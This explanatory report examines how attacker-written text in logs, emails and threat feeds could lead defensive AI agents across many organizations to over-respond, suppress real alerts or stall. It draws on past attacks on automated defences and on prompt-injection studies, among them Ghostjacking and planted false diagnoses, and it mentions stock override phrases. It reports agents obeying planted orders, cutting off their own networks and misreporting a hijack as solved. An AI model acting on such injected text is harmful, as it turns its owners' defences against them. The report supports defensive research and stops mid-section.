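# Attacker-written inputs that make many organizations' defensive AI agents cause harm at once

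## What do defensive AI agents read, and what can they do?

A defensive AI agent is a program built on a large language model that investigates signs of a cyberattack, then recommends or carries out a response. Companies use these agents in the security operations center (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organization's computers for attacks and respond to them. Human analysts used to do this work alone, and much of it is reading login records, suspicious emails, and lists of the programs running on a machine. Vendors such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike now sell agents that read the same material around the clock.

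Attackers write much of what defensive AI agents read. An attacker chooses the wording of a phishing email and the name of a malicious file, and can send the same text to thousands of organizations. If that text can influence an agent that is able to cut a machine off the network or delete a file, the attacker can use the agent to do damage.

### From event to response

Suppose an outsider sends an online shop's web server a request with database commands hidden inside it, a common way of trying to break in. The server adds a line to its log. It generates some of that line itself, such as the time and a code for success or failure. It copies the rest from the request, including the requested page address, the "user agent" text with which a browser identifies itself, and sometimes the whole body of the request. The visitor's software fills in those fields and can enter false information.

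The line then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects and stores an organization's logs and raises alerts when a log entry matches a rule. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software also raises alerts. It runs on each machine, detects threats, and can isolate the machine or delete files. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey by the training organization SANS, which asked 444 security practitioners what prompts their SOC to act. Endpoint alerts came first at 86%, compared with 78% for automated SIEM alerts and 77% for reports from ordinary users.

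The alert starts the agent, which fetches the log lines around the event and may look up the sender's address in a threat-intelligence feed, a shared, regularly updated list of addresses, files and descriptions linked to attacks. It may also fetch the company's own notes on earlier incidents. All of this goes into the model's prompt, and the model produces a verdict with a summary and a suggested next step. The agent, or an analyst who agrees with it, might then take a response action, which is a change made to stop the threat, such as having the firewall block the sender's address.

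An outsider can write part of that prompt. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists six log fields that an attacker can fill without a password or access to the internal network. One is the attempted username, so a failed login is enough to put text in the log. The table extends the list to other inputs that agents commonly read.

| Record | What an outsider can write | What the defender's systems write |
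|---|---|---|
| Web server log | Page address, user agent, request body | Time, reply code |
| Login log | Attempted username | Time, success or failure |
| DNS log (website names that machines look up) | The name itself | Which machine asked |
| Email | Subject, body, attachments, displayed sender name | Delivery time, results of sender checks |
| Endpoint record | Names and contents of the attacker's files, command lines | Process numbers, file fingerprints |
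| Threat-intelligence feed | Wording that a publisher copies from attackers' files | The publisher's own rating |

The division in this table is a simple case of provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and who could have written it. That record often gets lost before the data reaches the model. In the simplest design that Pandey and Bhujang tested, a program converts each log entry into a list of names and values and pastes it into the message, with the server's own timestamp next to the stranger's text.

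### What a response action breaks

Every response action works by taking something away, so it does harm when used in the wrong place. Some actions are much easier to undo than others.

| Response action | What breaks when the target is harmless | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine | The work done on it, and on a server every service that depends on it | Release from the console, or by hand if the machine cannot reach the console |
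| Disabling an account | One person's access, or the programs that run under a service account | Re-enable it, provided some administrator can still sign in |
| Blocking an address | Traffic from customers, partners or a cloud service behind that address | Delete the rule, once someone has found it |
| Removing email | Orders, invoices and warnings that staff never see | Restore it while the mail system still keeps a copy |
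| Deleting a file | Programs that need the file, or the data in it | Restore from quarantine, otherwise only from backup |

Isolation can be hard to undo, though it looks like the mildest of these actions. Microsoft describes an automatic version that blocks a workstation's outside connections, except the one to its security services, and ends after a set time unless an operator ends it sooner. But the release order has to reach the machine over a network. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* covers cases where it never arrives, including on computers that send all their traffic through a VPN and some behind automatically configured proxies. Somebody then has to take a script to the machine and run it there as an administrator. If several thousand machines need this at once, the result is a serious outage.

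Locking accounts can, in rare cases, do worse harm, because the people who would repair the damage also need accounts. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which automatic containment disabled every account, including the domain administrator's. Deleting a file or email can be permanent, though many products keep a copy for a while. So the lasting harm from most of these actions is lost time, and how much depends on whether staff quickly notice that their own defence caused the outage.

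### Why a log entry can act as an order

Indirect prompt injection is text that an attacker places in data a model will read, to change what the model does. It is called indirect because the attacker doesn't interact with the model directly. The attacker only needs to know or guess that some model will eventually read the data.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the stranger's log entry as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and computes its next token from the whole sequence. A database, by contrast, can receive a programmer's command and a customer's input through separate channels, so that it never runs the input as a command. Developers can label the untrusted text and train the model to give it less authority. Both help, but the labels are themselves tokens, and the training produces a strong tendency rather than a guarantee.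 In tests by Pandey and Bhujang, messages posing as a security administrator got an older, small model to label 68% of malicious log entries harmless. Wrapping the log fields in tags and telling the model that the contents were untrusted reduced this to 15%.

Handling attacker-written text safely is harder in security work than in, say, summarizing web pages, because the text is evidence and an agent that ignored it would be useless. The designer wants text in a log to affect the agent's verdict as a fact about the sender, never as a request from the sender. The model has to make that distinction each time by interpreting what the text means. The distinction doesn't protect against false evidence that contains no instructions.

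Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* connects this to an old idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into misusing them. An attacker who can influence the tickets, logs and manuals that the agent consults doesn't need to break into the agent or steal its credentials. From outside, the result looks like a mistake in routine incident response.

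### Over-response, suppression and stall

Three things can go wrong once an attacker's text has influenced an agent, and each requires the agent to have a different level of authority.

An over-response is a response action taken against something harmless or essential, such as isolating the payroll server or blocking the address of the company's own cloud provider. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the defender's own tools do the damage. The attack works only if the agent can take such actions itself or convince a person who can.

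Suppression is the opposite error, in which the text leads the agent to ignore or play down a real attack. The agent needs far less authority to make this error. If it can close alerts, it can suppress one directly, and if it only writes summaries, it can leave out the important part. Pandey and Bhujang found this second form easy to miss, since the summary often softens the description without giving a false verdict. Suppression does harm only where a real intrusion is under way, so an attacker who wants to use it against a thousand organizations has to attack each one.

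In a stall, the agent stops or refuses and doesn't finish its analysis. Help Net Security describes one route, in which an attacker fills the agent's searchable reference library with documents that provoke refusals, and the agent loops while the incident continues. An agent can stall even if it has no authority to act. A stall is also the most visible of the three, and a SOC that still has enough analysts can fall back on them.

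### How much authority agents have in late 2026

Vendors' default settings are fairly cautious about language-model agents and much bolder about older kinds of automation.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent is a good example of this caution. It starts automatically when a supported alert appears, such as an email that an employee has reported as phishing. It closes the alert if it concludes that the alert is false, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it concludes that the threat is real. The permissions that Microsoft lists let it read security data, manage alerts and, for email alerts, read message content. None of them would let it isolate a machine or disable an account, so the agent as shipped could be tricked into suppressing real alerts and could stall, but it could not over-respond.

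CrowdStrike sets similar limits. According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, its Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default, and its prebuilt agents produce only information, summaries and recommendations until an authorized member of the security team configures them to do more. In September 2026 CrowdStrike announced a workspace in which customers set the autonomy of each workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous execution. An agent's verdict can also trigger such a workflow, so the verdict may lead to an isolation even if the agent has no power to isolate anything itself.

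Microsoft's automatic attack disruption feature is more aggressive by default. It contains devices and disables accounts during an attack, and Microsoft has described it to small and medium businesses as "on by default". In one case that Microsoft published, a workstation was completely isolated 128 seconds after the first detection on it, with no human action in between. Customers can exclude devices and accounts, but Microsoft notes that even the "semi" automation level allows disruption without manual approval.

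Attack disruption is not a defensive agent in the sense used here. Microsoft says it weighs signals from many products with graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, which is quite different from a general model reading an email and choosing what to do. Microsoft also says it holds containment actions to at least 99% confidence on real production data, and that security teams can undo all of them. That figure is reassuring for ordinary conditions, but most attackers in production data were trying to avoid detection, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who wants to trigger it.

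Surveys suggest that most organizations keep a person in the loop, at least formally. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a second SANS survey, which had 536 responses and asked more about autonomy. It found 39% using AI for automated incident response, while 7% of those already using AI called their deployment fully autonomous. That is about one in twenty of all respondents, and the sample included only organizations that use AI or plan to.

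Vendors' surveys give higher figures. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 14% of organizations let AI act independently, 70% require human approval, and 13% accept recommendations only. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) cites a report by the security company Kai in which 32% allow automated remediation without approval, but that report mostly concerns the repair of known vulnerabilities, where a mistake means a bad patch rather than locked-out employees. None of these surveys separates language-model agents from other automation. A fair reading is that between one in twenty and one in seven organizations let some form of AI respond to attacks without human approval, and that fewer do so with an agent that reads attackers' text.

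Human approval may also fail to stop a harmful action. The analyst who approves an action has usually read the agent's summary but not the logs behind it, so a text that misled the agent may reach the analyst as a well-formatted recommendation. Crowley warns of output that no one on the team has the expertise to challenge. Two-thirds of the practitioners in Bromiley's survey said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, though not necessarily because of an attacker.

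### Sent out by a vendor, or sent in by an attacker

Security software has already failed in many organizations at once. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its EDR software, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

The faulty CrowdStrike update came from a vendor, which could have tested it on a few machines first and was able to stop sending it. An attacker's text would arrive in the emails and logs that the agents are meant to read. The attacker would choose when to send it, and no vendor could release it in stages or recall it. However, the CrowdStrike update ran on millions of copies of the same program, whereas an attacker's text would reach agents with different models, instructions and, as the default settings show, very different powers.

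A shared trigger is a single attacker-written input that reaches the agents of many organizations. If it makes them fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, the result is a correlated failure. Whether one input could make many organizations' agents harm their owners at the same time depends on how widely it can spread, how similar the agents are, and what checks, if any, a model's verdict must pass before it leads to a response action.

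## Have attackers turned automatic defences against their owners before?

Attackers turned automatic defences against their owners on a large scale at least once, long before security operations centres used language models. On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began treating a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small file utility as malware. According to *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder of Microsoft, 2013), somebody had planted hundreds of doctored harmless files the day before, and the company's automated systems had derived faulty detection rules from them. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Most of the other cases on record are experiments.

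An attacker can make a defence over-respond in two ways. The attacker can corrupt the defence's rule by feeding it false examples while it is still learning what to block, or leave the rule alone and plant something that matches it in the wrong place. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls the first a causative attack and the second an exploratory attack. When either leads to over-response, so that the defence blocks harmless things, the paper also calls it an availability attack.

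### The allergy attack

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread faster than people could write filters against them. In 2004 Kim and Karp described Autograph, a system that wrote the filters automatically. It first looked for machines that seemed infected, mainly because they were scanning (trying to connect to many addresses in turn). It then identified patterns of bytes in their traffic that were characteristic of the worm, and produced filters to block any traffic containing those patterns.

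Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an outsider could choose what an automatic signature generator blocked, which they called an allergy attack. In the version that Barreno and colleagues describe, the attacker's machine scans the network so that Autograph, one such generator, classifies it as infected. The machine then sends traffic that imitates ordinary requests for a particular resource. Autograph treats these requests as worm traffic and creates a filter that blocks them, shutting out legitimate users.

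In a 2007 follow-up, *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok argued that it isn't enough to check each new filter against a store of normal traffic and discard it if it would block too much. Normal traffic changes, so the store is always incomplete. A filter against pages that a news site will publish next week passes the check because their addresses aren't in the store yet. The check also has to tolerate a few false alarms, or it would reject useful filters too. Many pages on a large site get so few visits that blocking any one of them falls within that tolerance, so an attacker can plant a series of filters that each pass and together block much of the site.

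Autograph was a research system, so this demonstrated a weakness, not actual harm. Meanwhile, commercial antivirus companies had begun to write detection rules automatically in a similar way, partly from files that strangers submitted.

### False positives planted through shared scanning

VirusTotal is a website that runs a submitted file through many companies' antivirus scanners and shares the results with those companies. This helped them find new malware quickly, but it also tempted them to copy one another's detections. Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, attributed this to product tests. Testers had too many files to check by hand, so they often counted a file as malicious if enough scanners did. A company could therefore lose marks for correctly judging a file to be clean.

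According to Kalkuhl, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners detected the file. Kaspersky then repeated the experiment with 20 clean files, adding false detections for ten of them. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were detecting those ten, according to Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist.

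Researchers at ESET, a rival company, thought the "up to" made the result sound stronger than it was. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), they wrote that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had merely called them suspicious. They also said the experiment itself might have done some harm, since at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler. But they agreed that a false positive could spread through the industry very quickly if companies added detections without checking the files. Soon afterwards, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley said they agreed on all major points.

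A third company, Dr.Web, reported much the same thing. Its head, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and clearly explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files. A week later half of the antivirus products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them itself.

The 2013 attack on Microsoft exploited this arrangement. According to Batchelder and Jia's slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), someone anonymously submitted about 300 clean files with fragments of antivirus detection patterns hidden inside them between March 6 and April 12. Microsoft's automation misclassified these as disguised malware and generated a rule from the clean part of the code, so the rule also matched the genuine software. A partner company that had copied one of Microsoft's rules made the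 same kind of error. A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began on April 29 and nearly caused another false detection.

Microsoft corrected the March errors within eight hours. It then changed its systems to recognize doctored clean files, required an exact fingerprint match for one weak type of rule, and stopped giving weight to other companies' detections. The doctored files were harder to remove from circulation. In August, two of them turned up in the test collection of AV-Test, an independent laboratory, where they could have worsened the results of a product that correctly ignored them.

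Nobody has established who was responsible. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters story carried by iTnews in August 2015, reported two anonymous former Kaspersky employees' claims that the company had spent more than ten years tricking Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals into classifying clean files as malicious. They said the activity peaked between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that its 2010 experiment had been a single public demonstration and that an unknown party had tricked Kaspersky itself into misclassifying clean files in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer attack. An Avast executive suspected malware writers of playing a prank on the industry.

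The evidence that the attacks happened is much stronger than the evidence of who carried them out. Microsoft, Avast, AVG and Kaspersky all described being targeted. AVG's former technology chief recalled about four waves a year over four years, which stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection engine. This is the closest precedent for a shared trigger, since one party's crafted input led to harmful actions on machines belonging to many unrelated owners. It falls between the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 and an attacker's email, because the attacker wrote the input but the harm reached customers through a vendor's rules, which the vendor could correct centrally.

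### Deleting a database from outside

Ten years later, Bar and Cohen (2023), researchers at the security company SafeBreach, found a way to cause this kind of harm without corrupting any rule. Endpoint products recognize known malware partly by byte signatures, which are short sequences of bytes taken from malicious files that do nothing on their own. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, they asked what would happen if an outsider got one of these sequences written into a file that the owner needs.

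An outsider can easily do this through the web server logs described earlier, or by signing up at a shopping site that copies each new customer's details into its database. Bar and Cohen submitted a suitable sequence to test systems in this way, without needing a password, and Microsoft Defender judged the whole log or database to be malware and deleted it. They report success with MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MongoDB, which a great many websites use to store their data. Defender comes with Windows and runs on hundreds of millions of machines. The same sequence also worked on Kaspersky's endpoint product for Linux.

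Other products did better, for various reasons:

| Product | Result in SafeBreach's tests |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | Deleted logs and whole databases |
| Kaspersky endpoint product for Linux | Deleted logs and whole databases |
| AVG, Avast | Scanned only certain file types, so fewer files were at risk |
| Trend Micro | Reacted only if the sequence came at the very start of a file |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Cortex XDR, SentinelOne | Not affected; they rely on machine learning instead of byte signatures |

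Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* lists Cortex XDR as vulnerable, but this conflicts with what Bar and Cohen wrote in 2023 and the slides from their later talk.

Bar and Cohen's talk, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, covered the problem into 2024. They had found that attackers could make Defender delete its own record of past detections. They also described secondary damage in Splunk, a widely used SIEM, which takes in the planted sequence along with the logs.

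Microsoft had trouble fixing it. The company received the first report in January 2023 and released a patch in April. The patch protected databases and Windows event logs but left web server logs exposed. In August Bar and Cohen reported that it also did not protect databases in an older MySQL storage format. In December Microsoft released a second patch, which made Defender leave a file alone if its contents had the expected structure. The researchers bypassed that too, and their third report again listed MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB as open to remote deletion. They also showed that real malware could imitate the exempted structure and escape detection, so a patch meant to stop over-response had made suppression easier.

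Microsoft said it had made several improvements, that customers could choose a mode without automatic deletion, and that its approach struck "a good balance" between the risks and what users expect. Kaspersky said the behaviour wasn't a security vulnerability but that it was planning improvements. Techzine reports that the company later released a patch.

SafeBreach sells software that tests for weaknesses like this one, so it has an interest in making them sound serious, but Microsoft's two patches confirm the main finding. The researchers describe tests, and they don't report that any criminal has deleted a company's database this way.

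### Forged addresses and censorship equipment

An intrusion-prevention system watches network traffic and blocks the sources of attacks. The sender of a packet writes the source address on it and can write a false one. In principle, someone could send attacks that appear to come from a company's business partner, causing the company's own equipment to block the partner. Barreno and colleagues described this possibility only as a hypothetical. They suspected that attackers seldom bother, because there are easier ways to knock a service offline.

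The better-known danger in the early years was overload, which is closer to stalling a defence than to making it overreact. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes a stir in March 2001, when the FBI warned of a program called Stick. It flooded intrusion detectors with traffic that matched their rules, burying real alerts among false ones.

The best measurements of blocking triggered by forged addresses come from national censorship systems, which work like intrusion-prevention systems on a huge scale. After cutting off a forbidden request, some of them also block innocent traffic between the same two machines for a minute or more. In *Your Censor is My Censor* (2021), Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues used this to cut off communication between two machines that had done nothing wrong. They sent forbidden requests that appeared to come from one of them, and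 the censor then blocked the real traffic between the two.

The researchers attacked only machines they controlled, through a service at the University of Washington that sends forged packets to recipients who have agreed to receive them. In Iran, every attempt succeeded. In Kazakhstan, every attempt succeeded with requests for encrypted websites, but unencrypted requests failed against some victims. In China, the success rate ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the protocol and on where the attacker's and victim's machines were. The researchers think that the Chinese system consists of many separate devices that don't share information about whom they are blocking, so the attack fails when the attacker's packets and the victim's pass through different devices.

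The attack needed little traffic. In China, four packets every three minutes could keep a block in place. Kazakhstan's system required more because it tracks the exact connection, so the attacker has to cover all 65,535 port numbers that the victim's machine might be using. That came to about 1,093 packets, or some 600 kilobits, per second, which is still modest for an ordinary internet connection. In Iran and Kazakhstan, the victim's own attempts to reconnect prolonged the block by restarting its timer. However, the attacker needs a network that lets forged packets out, and usually has to be on the same side of the censor as the victim.

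Bock and colleagues contacted several national incident-response teams but never heard back. They knew of no real-world use of the attack, though they thought it would be extremely hard to detect. In related work, Bock, Alaraj and colleagues found that attackers can also use ordinary firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems, in countries without national censorship, to flood a victim with traffic.

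In one earlier case, outsiders did steer a censor. The developers of VPN Gate, which helps people get round censorship, realized in 2014 that China's firewall was collecting the server addresses they published and blocking them without checking. So they mixed innocent addresses into the list. Bock and colleagues recount that the developers could control which addresses the firewall blocked for two days, until its operators added a check. A company that blocks every address in a threat-intelligence feed, or lets an agent do so, trusts the feed's publisher in much the same way.

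### What recurs, and what language models change

| Case | Shared rule | Who could supply the input | Automatic action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy attack, 2006–2007 | Filter protecting a whole network | Anyone able to send it traffic | Block matching traffic | Experiment |
| Attack on Microsoft, 2013 | Antivirus rules used by all customers | Anyone able to submit a file | Quarantine the file | Real attack |
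| VPN Gate, 2014 | National blocklist | Publisher of a list the censor copied | Block the address | Real, by the list's publisher |
| Remote deletion, 2023–2024 | Byte signatures in two products | Any visitor to a website | Delete a log or database | Experiment |
| Censorship equipment, 2021 | National filter | Anyone able to forge packets | Cut a connection | Experiment |

All five cases involved a shared rule, an input that outsiders could supply and an automatic action. Each repair that worked, or at least helped, weakened one of these elements. Microsoft narrowed its rules in 2013, the operators of China's firewall began checking the addresses they copied, and Defender's customers can turn off automatic deletion.

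Defensive agents can combine the same three ingredients, but the rule is much harder to inspect. An engineer can read a byte signature, see which harmless file it matches, and withdraw it, but a language model that obeys a sentence in a log has no corresponding line to delete. Retraining or a new instruction may make the model less likely to obey, but the attacker can reword the sentence. Defender's second patch suggests that such fixes could cause problems of their own, since a model told to distrust alarming text too readily might start to ignore real attacks.

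A language model also lets an attacker put the trigger somewhere other than the target. A byte signature flags the file that contains it, so Bar and Cohen had to get their sequence inside the database they wanted to delete. Forged packets can implicate another machine, but only by its address, while ordinary text can implicate almost anything it describes. If an email contains false evidence that the payroll server is spreading malware, an agent that accepts the evidence and has the authority to act may isolate a server the attacker has never been able to reach.

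But a model can use context that a signature can't. A competent analyst wouldn't delete a customer database because one customer's name contains a scrap of malware, and a capable model probably wouldn't either. The three machine-learning products that passed SafeBreach's test are only weak evidence for this, because they passed by not using byte signatures, and Bar and Cohen don't report trying inputs designed to fool the methods they do use.

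Text attacks may also be less reliable than the older attacks. Two machines running the same version of Defender with the same settings and signatures should give the same verdict on the same bytes in the same kind of file. A model's output depends on the rest of its prompt as well as the text, and may differ between two readings of the same email. So an attacker who sends one text to a thousand organizations can't assume it will work against every agent if it works against one.

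## How can an attacker's text make a defensive agent act against its owner?

An attacker who can write only a log line or an email needs the agent to take the harmful step. The attacker can instruct the agent to take it or give the agent a reason to. Developers have trained models to resist such instructions, but attacks that supply a reason have been harder to stop.

| Route | Abstract example | The agent's mistake |
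|---|---|---|
| Order | A field in a web request tells its reader to block a certain address | Treating data as an instruction |
| Claimed authority | The same request appears to come from the head of security | Believing a false claim about who wrote the text |
| False diagnosis | An error message blames an outage on a security setting and recommends turning it off | Accepting a wrong cause and the remedy that goes with it |
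| False implication | Forged records make the login server look infected | Containing a harmless machine that everyone needs |

One text can combine several of these routes.

### Orders and claims of authority

Giving the agent a plain order is the best-known method and often the weakest. Pandey and Bhujang added plain orders to malicious log entries, telling GPT-4o mini to disregard its instructions and call the entry harmless. The model never labelled an entry harmless, even with no defence in place. On other tasks, also without defences, plain orders swayed 7% of its summaries and 9% of its recommendations. Orders disguised as encoded data failed on every task, but text that seemed to come from a security administrator got the model to mislabel 68% of entries.

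Claims of authority work partly because some people in a SOC can overrule an alert. Analysts add notes to incidents and administrators exempt known machines, and a useful agent has to respect those decisions. If the model receives both an analyst's note and an attacker's text in a log field as plain text, it may have little basis for telling them apart.

Pandey and Bhujang also tried imitating the prompt's layout, with text that looked like the end of the log followed by a finished verdict. This fooled the model on only 17% of entries when it had to choose a label. But when it had to write a summary, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. These are all forms of suppression, and the researchers didn't test whether similar wording could get an agent to isolate a machine.

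Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (2026), tested a GPT-4 agent that could take actions. It handled 50 synthetic incidents, ten of which had instructions planted in the logs. Addington reports that the agent often followed the planted instructions over its own, for example when someone claiming to be the chief executive asked in a log line for an exemption from blocking.

In August 2026, the Israeli security startup Tenet used the DEF CON hacking conference to demonstrate Ghostjacking, an attack on a much newer product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the attack starts with a malicious request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks and copies word for word into its log. When an analyst asks Claude Code to review the blocked request, the agent follows the instructions in it, changes the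 DNS settings so that the company's domain leads to the attacker, and reports the problem as solved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten.

So a model that ignores the familiar phrases may still obey a better-written order. In one lab test, Tenet had an AI agent write an attack against another, and each refusal from the target revealed wording that it would accept. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so it has an interest in alarming results. Claude Code is also a general coding agent, and the default restrictions on SOC products described earlier would prevent a change like this one. But an analyst who gives a general agent access to the firewall's log and the DNS settings has built a defensive agent without those restrictions.

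### A false diagnosis

The most detailed study of planted diagnoses comes from AIOps (AI for IT operations), a neighbouring field in which agents find and repair faults in an organization's software. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tried to make such agents damage the systems they look after.

The attacker in their study is an outsider with no privileged access who doesn't know which agent or model the target uses. The target has a public website or similar interface, and some of what visitors send ends up in its telemetry, meaning the logs, performance figures and request records that show how a system is running. The attacker wants the agent to choose a repair that makes the system less secure. The repair must also look sensible, because a person may need to approve it.

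The attacker first finds out what outsiders can learn about the target's software, then writes a short text that blames a fault on a plausible cause and recommends a harmful repair. Next, the attacker sends the application requests that contain this text and cause errors, since applications often record a visitor's input when a request fails. Enough errors raise an alert, which starts the agent. While looking for the cause, the agent reads the planted explanation and proposes the repair. If the organization carries it out, the attacker can exploit the new weakness.

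The attacker therefore causes the errors and supplies the explanation for them. The errors are real, so an agent that checks whether the system has a problem will find one.

In one run on a test version of a social network, the agent looked at several performance figures before it opened the web server's logs and found the planted text. It concluded that outdated server software was causing the errors and recommended an upgrade from a source the attacker had named. It added the exact version of the server software, which the attacker's text hadn't mentioned. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often added true local details like this. They worry that such details make a false diagnosis more convincing to a person or second model checking it.

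Tenet showed how a false diagnosis can pass from one agent to another. The AI agent of Sentry, a service that collects reports of software errors, read a fake error report and passed the fake repair to a coding agent as its own conclusion. The repair now looked like the Sentry agent's recommendation, with no sign that it came from the error report, and the coding agent trusted it and ran the attacker's code.

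#### Why a diagnosis works where an order fails

If an operator has asked an agent to find a fault, an attacker's order to do something else is out of place, and a well-trained model has good reason to ignore it. But a false diagnosis looks like the answer the agent is searching for. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its objective without doing what its designers wanted, and in this case an attacker leaves the shortcut for the agent to find.

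The planted diagnosis was partly an order, because it included a recommended repair. But the researchers also ran a test in which they kept the harmful repair and replaced the false cause with ten stock prompt-injection openings, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or requests to play a character without rules. None of these worked, even in the setting that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognized the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the text.

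These openings were crude, and several had nothing to do with IT work. The comparison is good evidence that a false cause works better than a clumsy order, but it doesn't show how a false cause would compare with an order as carefully worded as Tenet's.

#### Results

The main experiment covered two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), two agent designs, three test applications and three harmful repairs: adding an untrusted software source, returning to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each combination five times, for 180 trials, and report an average success rate of 90%. They counted a trial as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

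The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1. It also succeeded more often on the social network (97%) than on a hotel-booking system (82%), where the attacker's text could enter the records only as part of a web address. The address encoding garbled the text, and the agent sometimes ignored it. In an online shop, the agent was less likely to come across the planted text because it had so much other data to read.

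Some agents inspect a system on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert. The attack worked in 11 of 15 runs against agents of this kind, which used the combination of model and agent design that had been hardest to fool.

Filters designed to detect prompt injection hardly helped. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted texts, and a research system called DataSentinel flagged 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless text. The filters probably missed so much because they look for attempts to take control of a model, and a fault report with a bad recommendation looks much like any other fault report. The researchers' own defence, which replaces outsiders' text with neutral labels before the agent reads the records, worked better.

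Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and the gap between them suggests that newer models would resist more often. But Tenet's result is a reason not to assume that they would resist reliably.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the attack would work in a SOC. Pasquini and colleagues expect it to transfer readily because SOC agents read similar logs and work in a similar way, but they didn't test this. SOC agents may be harder to fool with repair advice in a stranger's failed request, because they are looking for an attacker, whereas IT agents are looking for a fault and will welcome an explanation wherever they find it. An attacker may do better to direct a SOC agent's suspicion at somebody else.

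### Turning suspicion on an essential system

The usual response to a machine that seems hostile is to isolate or block it. An attacker who can make an essential machine look hostile therefore doesn't need to tell the agent to cut it off.

Five of Addington's 50 incidents used forged logs that implicated the organization's own systems. Without safeguards, the agent took a destructive or incorrect action in 22% of cases across these five incidents and the ten with planted instructions. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two groups. In another test, with most safeguards on but no check on where the evidence came from, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with only 22% when there were no safeguards. The 22% suggests that the problem exists but isn't a reliable measure of how common it is.

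Addington also points out that a response to a real threat can still do serious harm. Some attackers smuggle data out of a network inside DNS lookups, which pass through the organization's DNS server. An agent that blocks this server stops the smuggling but also makes the network unusable. An attacker who already controls one machine could provoke this response by sending such lookups, without having to fake evidence against the server.

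Nguyen reports the most direct demonstration of an over-response. Nguyen used a deployed detection-and-response system in which a language model read the logs and sent its decisions to the firewall without human review. The attacker had no access to the SOC and could only cause activity on a monitored machine that the system would log. Nguyen calls this kind of attack "actuator hijacking", after the part of a machine that carries out a command.

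Nguyen divides actuator hijacking into five categories:

- detection suppression
- adversarial enforcement, or self-DoS (a denial of service that the defender inflicts on itself)
- blast-radius leverage
- incident-integrity manipulation
- context bleed

Earlier sections called the first one suppression, and self-DoS is a form of over-response. Judging by their names, the other three concern actions that affect more than they should, tampering with the account of an incident, and material from one context influencing decisions in another.

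Nguyen ran eight scenarios across four attack categories. Three of the scenarios hijacked the undefended system, and in one, the system blocked its own network gateway, the device that connects a local network to the outside. None succeeded against Nguyen's full defence, which requires every detail of an action to come from a trusted data field.

Eight scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample of possible attacks, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. Nguyen also cautions that the study covers one model and one deployment. But even one success shows that activity an attacker causes on one machine can lead an agent to cut off its owner's network.

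### What the text has to name

To harm one company, an attacker can name that company's payroll server, but to harm thousands with the same text, the attacker must choose a target that all of them have.

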